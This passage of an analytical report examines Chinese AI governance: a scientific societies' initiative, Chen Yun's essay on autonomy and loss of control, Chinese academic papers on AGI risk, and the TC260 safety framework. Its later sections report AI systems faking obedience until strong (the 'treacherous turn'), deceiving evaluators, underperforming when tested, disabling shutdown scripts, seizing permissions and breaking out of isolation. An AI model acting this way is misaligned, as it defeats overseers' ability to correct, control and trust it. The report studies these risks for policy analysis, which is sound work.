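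| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | The same phrase |
| Rival blocs | Against "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies | Against "exclusive 'small circles'" and "unreasonable" monopolies |
| UN institution | Support for discussions on creating one | Commitment to advance the process |
| "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | Applies to AI technology | Applies to research integrity and publishing |
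| Self-replication and escape | Absent | Potential systemic risks |
| Military use and terrorism | Prudence and joint prevention | Absent |
| Open-source AI | Support | Absent |

The first three headings in the societies' text also match, in order, Xi Jinping's formula that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" (有益、安全、公平), which Cui Shuang (2026) quotes in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. All of this was still current policy in 2026. The government had resubmitted its 2023 text to a UN commission in November 2025 (China, 2025).

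The societies' text draws more loosely on the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Yao and colleagues treat the plan as the start of a move from principles to institutions, training and concrete projects. The societies also want to help developing countries, but they announce no project, budget or partner. In this respect their text is more like the 2023 proposal.

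### Self-government or diplomacy?

There is a strong case that the initiative supports state diplomacy. CAST, with its Party leadership group, organised the drafting. The preamble praises China's position before mentioning the societies' own duties, and the initiative's attack on "technological hegemony" matches China's complaints about American restrictions. The timing also suited the government. In July, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project, in Shanghai. Mao Li (2026), in a Science and Technology Daily commentary, called this a move from advocating ideas to building platforms. A statement from scientists helps such a project look like more than one government's plan.

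The other reading still has some support. Ethics review, publishing standards and public explanation are matters for scientists themselves, and one of the drafters is the national society of science journal editors, whose members could act on the publishing commitment. The references to self-replication and escape go beyond the government's 2023 text and sound like the concerns of AI safety researchers. But by July the government was using similar language about danger. In the chair's statement from the 2026 World AI Conference, the Chinese hosts asked leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently and put guardrails on their models.

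The two purposes can also coexist. Yao and colleagues recommend "track two" dialogue, in which scholars talk when official channels are blocked, because scholars are freer to explore ideas before governments commit themselves. Chinese scientific societies could do this well, since foreign researchers know many of their members. But their usefulness depends on saying what officials can't yet say, and most of the initiative repeats earlier official statements.

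Chinese scholars have shown more independence elsewhere. *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that in March 2023 a group of bioethicists, lawyers and scientists condemned He Jiankui, who was advertising a new gene therapy after leaving prison. The group also urged the authorities to be more accountable and protested against censorship and secrecy. The sixteen organisations ask nothing comparable of the Chinese government. As written, their initiative is mainly diplomacy, with a few commitments that could become self-government if the societies began to enforce them.

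## Human autonomy and losing control of AI

On 13 April 2026, the day CAST launched its initiative, Keji Daobao published Chen Yun's essay on AI and human autonomy. The societies behind the initiative listed loss of control as one of several technical risks. Chen treats AI escaping its makers' control and people letting an app choose their dinner as parts of the same problem. The journal classes the essay as commentary in its English record (Chen (2026), *Digital governance in the AI era*).

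### Weber and the two camps

Chen starts from a distinction by the German sociologist Max Weber. In Chen's summary, value rationality (价值理性) concerns whether a goal is right, and instrumental rationality (工具理性) concerns how efficiently people reach it. Someone who takes the best-paid job without asking whether the work is legal is using only instrumental rationality. Weber's "iron cage" is a society that runs smoothly while the people in it lose their sense of purpose.

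Chen thinks the two kinds of rationality can support each other, as when electric cars serve both growth and the environment. Chen calls this combination "Weber's proposition", but Weber was less hopeful. For him, value-rational action meant doing what one believes is right whatever the result, such as keeping a promise even when doing so is ruinous, and that can conflict with efficiency permanently.

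Chen sees the same tension in AI between two camps. Supporters of "effective accelerationism" (有效加速主义) regard AI as the next step in evolution, oppose government regulation and could accept machines replacing people. Supporters of "superalignment" (超级对齐主义) want to tie AI's goals to human values before it becomes too powerful, even if this slows development somewhat. The article *人工智能"有效加速"与"超级对齐"发展观辨析* (2024) had already treated the two outlooks as the main rivals in the industry and proposed combining them.

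Superalignment, however, began as a technical research programme. OpenAI set up a team of that name in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an AI that would do much of the research. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, when both leaders left. Its members were not really a political group favouring caution, since they worked for a company that was trying to build those systems.

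Chen presents OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as a battle between the camps. Chen cites Reuters for the claim that the trigger was Q*, a model whose progress had alarmed the board, but concedes in a footnote that OpenAI released no details and that outside discussion of Q* is mostly guesswork. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever also fits badly into Chen's scheme, because he backed the dismissal and then signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

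### Platforms, jobs and suitable technology

Chen takes the term "technofeudalism" (技术封建主义) from Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, and the French economist Cédric Durand. They compare large platforms to medieval estates. Amazon and Google own their marketplaces, so sellers pay them a cut of 30% or more, much as tenants paid rent. Couriers and warehouse staff take orders from an algorithm. Ordinary users are the serfs, whose unpaid posts and clicks improve the platform's systems. A driver can leave Uber for a rival, but will find much the same terms. Chen adds that algorithms increasingly decide what people buy, eat and even want, and calls AI the "electronic parents" of adults.

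The comparison works better for sellers than for users. A shop that finds all its customers through one platform has little bargaining power, and competition law exists for such cases. But unlike a serf, who couldn't leave the land, a user can close an account, and the service is free. Platforms' influence on what people want is a separate harm from high rents and needs a different remedy, such as the existing right to turn off personalised recommendations.

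Chen's example of a remedy for the rents is wrong. Chen writes that the European Union began taxing technology companies at 3% of revenue at the end of 2018 and persisted despite American opposition. The European Commission did propose such a tax in March 2018, but the member states could not agree on it, and France and several other countries introduced their own. The thresholds Chen lists, such as €7 million in annual revenue or 100,000 users, come from a separate proposal on where companies should pay tax on their profits. The member states' failure to agree on a tax is a bad sign for the global regulator that Chen proposes later.

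Chen is more persuasive about jobs, comparing companies that replace staff with AI to people near the front at an open-air film who stand up to see better. Those behind climb on stools or push forward, and in the end nobody can watch properly. Economists call this a fallacy of composition (合成的谬误), because everyone acts sensibly but the crowd is worse off. In the same way, each company cuts its own costs, but society gets mass unemployment, poverty and class conflict. In the film example, Chen would have an authority build tiered seats in a semicircle and assign places by lot or in rotation.

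The analogy is imperfect because even the people who stood up first in the cinema gain nothing in the end, whereas a company that automates may keep its profits while its former staff bear the losses. That is a conflict of interests rather than a failure to coordinate. The fallacy of composition would apply if so many people lost their wages that companies ran out of customers, but Chen doesn't make this argument. Chen wants a "Pareto improvement", a change that benefits some people and harms nobody, which would require compensating the workers. Chen mentions a robot tax and retraining, citing Siemens technicians who have become AI trainers, but doesn't estimate the cost of either.

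Chen's evidence that the crisis has begun is thin:

- **Goldman Sachs.** Chen writes that the bank predicted in 2023 that generative AI would replace 300 million jobs. The bank's figure was for the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs exposed to automation, and it expected AI to assist many of these workers rather than replace them.
- **The French strike.** Chen writes that more than 100,000 people in France joined a strike against AI in 2024. A strike of that size should be easy to document, but Chen names no union, date or source. The claim should carry no weight.
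- **The speed of change.** Chen compares the half-century from the steam engine to widespread railways with the two years from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The railway figure is the time a technology took to spread through society. The other figure, which should be nearly three years, is the gap between two versions of a product.

In the third argument, Chen follows the agricultural economist Yujiro Hayami in preferring "suitable" technology (最适技术) to the most advanced. North American farms mechanised early because land was plentiful and labour expensive. East Asia had more farm workers than it needed, so machines made little sense there until industry drew people off the land. Chen concludes that a society should adopt AI at a pace that suits its laws and its people. Fully digital services shut out many old people, as well as foreigners without a Chinese phone number or bank card, so Chen wants to keep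 other ways of using them.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from Hayami's theory, in which farmers choose the suitable technology because it is cheaper for them. If AI becomes cheaper than even low-paid staff, the theory predicts that everyone will adopt it quickly. Chen's better reasons for going slowly are risks that prices don't reflect, such as leaks of private data and the carbon emissions from training large models.

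### Chen's remedies

Four of the five remedies are cultural or educational. Chen wants people to defend their own judgement and to balance cleverness (智) with benevolence (仁), drawing on Confucian, Daoist and Socratic thought. Schools would use an "ethics collider", in which students play engineers, salespeople, safety advocates, users and regulators in an enlarged OpenAI board meeting. Adults would read away from screens for an hour a day, actively search for information and build ties with their neighbours.

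The fifth remedy is a global AI regulatory committee. Chen points out that AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doesn't propose any members, powers or budget for the committee.

The essay ends with a humanist manifesto, which has four articles:

1. Technology should know when to withdraw. AI should stay silent in moments of art, solitude and mourning.
2. Bodily experience should counter "digital emptiness". Schools should value touching soil as highly as programming neural networks.
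3. Algorithms should protect happy accidents. Cities should keep "inefficient" public spaces where people of different classes and cultures meet by chance.
4. People should set a boundary with machines in the spirit of the Confucian mean. AI may excel as a tool, but people should be cautious about its part in decisions and strict where values are at stake.

Chen fears both a slow loss of control, in which people gradually stop deciding for themselves, and a fast one, in which a self-improving AI outgrows human control within days or even hours. The remedies suit the slow loss fairly well, since a person who reads widely and checks sources is harder to steer. They do almost nothing about the fast one, because these habits can't stop a system that has disabled its own off switch. The fourth article comes closest to addressing the fast loss, but a developer could not tell from it which decisions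 to keep away from AI.

Chen could reply that strict rules need public pressure first. Consumer movements pushed companies into accepting duties to workers and the environment, and Chen hopes for a similar awakening over AI. Such pressure could work for products that people buy, but it would work less well for a model that a company uses only internally, because there are no customers to boycott it.

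Chen also finds hope in the example of the Club of Rome, a think tank that warned in 1972 of collapse if growth continued unchecked. Chen writes that the collapse never came, because people listened. But Chen also says the warning was about the first half of this century, which has 24 years left.

Chen's evidence for a coming "awakening" is also weak. It comes from a chat site for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.53 million registered agents within days. Some of the agents complained about their "masters", and Chen thinks they seem to be expressing a self. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of complaints about bosses, so one would expect such posts even from agents that have no self.

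### Human-engaged computing

Wang Chen and Ren Xiangshi treat a similar concern as a design question in *从人机交互到人机共协计算* ("From human-computer interaction to human-engaged computing"; 2024, issue 8). The article lists affiliations with Kochi University of Technology in Japan and an international association of Chinese researchers in the field. They use the biological term "antibiosis", a relationship in which one organism harms another, to describe the harm computers can do to people. They propose a healthier relationship in their theory of human-engaged computing (人机共协计算), which is built on body (身), intellect (知) and *xin* (心), the Chinese word for heart and mind together.

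In a later article for the journal, Wang and Ren argue that designers have catered to bodily comfort and knowledge but neglected *xin*. They trace society's unsustainable habits to unrest in the human mind, and want designers to rebuild the basic mechanisms of digital technology around a calm mind. Chen approvingly quotes their 2024 article for the idea that only the goodness of *xin* can keep powerful technology from being misused.

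Design has a big advantage over education because default settings reach even people who would never take a philosophy class. But Wang and Ren trace nearly everything to the mind and give little weight to companies that profit from restless users. Designers would also need a way to measure whether a product calms people. And the approach assumes the system behaves as its designers intended, so it can't help with the fast loss of control.

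*迈向人机共生时代* ("Towards an era of human-machine symbiosis"), by Zhu Ao, Liu Huashuo, Yuan Peijun and colleagues (2025), also in Keji Daobao, reviews how to divide decisions so that the machine has neither too much power nor too little, and how to keep people from trusting it too much or too little. These problems are more manageable because researchers can test both in experiments. The philosophers Sun and Wang (2026) describe where a bad division might lead. In what they call "reverse value alignment", AI reshapes human values through deception, a transfer of sovereignty and finally "reverse colonisation".

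### Researchers in the two academies' journals

Five years before Chen's essay, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal published a much more technical account of losing control of AI, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence"), by Liu Yuqing, Gao Wen and colleagues (2021). Gao is a leading computer scientist and a member of the academy, which paid for the work as part of a consulting project. The paper assessed three aspects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to handle all kinds of intelligent tasks.

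The first is ability. Liu, Gao and colleagues picture human skills as a landscape and computers' abilities as a rising sea. The critical point comes when computers can design AI themselves, because people then no longer control how the algorithms develop.

The second is motivation. A weak AI obeys because people can control it, so they can learn little from its obedience about what it will do once it is stronger than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn" (背叛转折).

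The third is behaviour. Liu, Gao and colleagues compare people and AGI to an employer and an agent with its own plans. Good behaviour in early tests therefore doesn't prove that an AGI will be reliable later.

They propose explicit rules for each action, continuous monitoring that can interrupt the system, and technical standards. They also examine four of Bostrom's ways to give an AI safe motives and find problems with several. For example, a fixed rule such as "do not harm people" leaves "harm" undefined, and an AI told to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles. They consider teaching an AI human values more promising, but admit that copying what evolution did over thousands of years would be very hard.

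The paper is more useful than Chen's essay for anyone who has to build or inspect a system. But it has a weakness too, because monitoring relies on behaviour that a treacherous system would fake. Liu, Gao and colleagues also tied much of the danger to machine consciousness and expected AGI to come from computers modelled on the brain. They acknowledged that Chinese researchers and companies had paid little attention to AGI safety.

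Later work in the journal deals more with present systems. Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin, Chen Jiyun and colleagues (2025) grade the risks of large language models as high, medium or low, using standard "risk label cards" to break down real incidents. They divide the risks into those inside the model and those in its use, so escape from human control has no main heading of its own.

Computer scientists writing in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin in 2025 did treat control as a separate goal. They want an algorithm's decisions to be trustworthy, its services open to regulation, and the whole system of people and machines controllable. One of the open scientific problems they list is how to detect the tipping point of such a system. This problem is close to Chen's slow loss of control, but they treat it as something to measure.

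Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is closer to Chen in tone. In an interview with the Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), Zeng said that the current method of training models on human feedback may well fail for superintelligence, and that it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety. Zeng hopes AI can develop its own moral intuition and empathy, but Chen thinks AI cannot understand benevolence because it has no body and feels no pain. If Chen is right, Zeng's preferred solution is impossible and outside controls matter even more.

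Some Chinese scholars think the whole subject is overblown. Wu Jing and Dong Yize (2026), in *超级智能是AI领域的新"话术"吗* ("Is superintelligence just another buzzword in AI?"), argue that the AI industry hypes superintelligence to win resources and commercial power. Companies do have that motive, but the risk could still be real.

### The official safety framework

China's latest official guidance is the *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0"), which is not a law. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released it on 14 September 2026, working under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Earlier versions came out in 2024 and 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 version.

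TC260 now takes the risk of a fast loss of control seriously. In the preface, the committee writes that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people must watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. One of the five principles includes preventing loss of control, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The committee also wants research into agreed rules for catastrophic risks.

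TC260 warns that models may seize permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. The reports also describe models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The break-ins resemble the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated that attack.

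The AI in these examples need not be conscious. The committee points out that an agent can attack a network while pursuing a legitimate task. Regulators can therefore demand tests and limits without deciding whether AI has a self, a question that takes up much of Chen's essay.

TC260 still names innovation as the first priority in its framework and wants regulatory sandboxes that leave room for mistakes. It does not call for a halt to AI development. This fits CNA's judgement in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The committee would grade risks by a system's use, intelligence and scale, and match the safeguards to the grade. The framework includes a nine-page appendix on AI agents.

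The slow loss of autonomy also appears in official writing. TC260 lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the risks of robots that live closely with people. In July 2026 the Party journal Qiushi published a commentary by Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"). The title fits Chen's argument, but the commentary does not endorse Chen's views on feudal platforms or a global regulator.

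Much depends on whether anyone can carry out the tests. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said that China still urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails.
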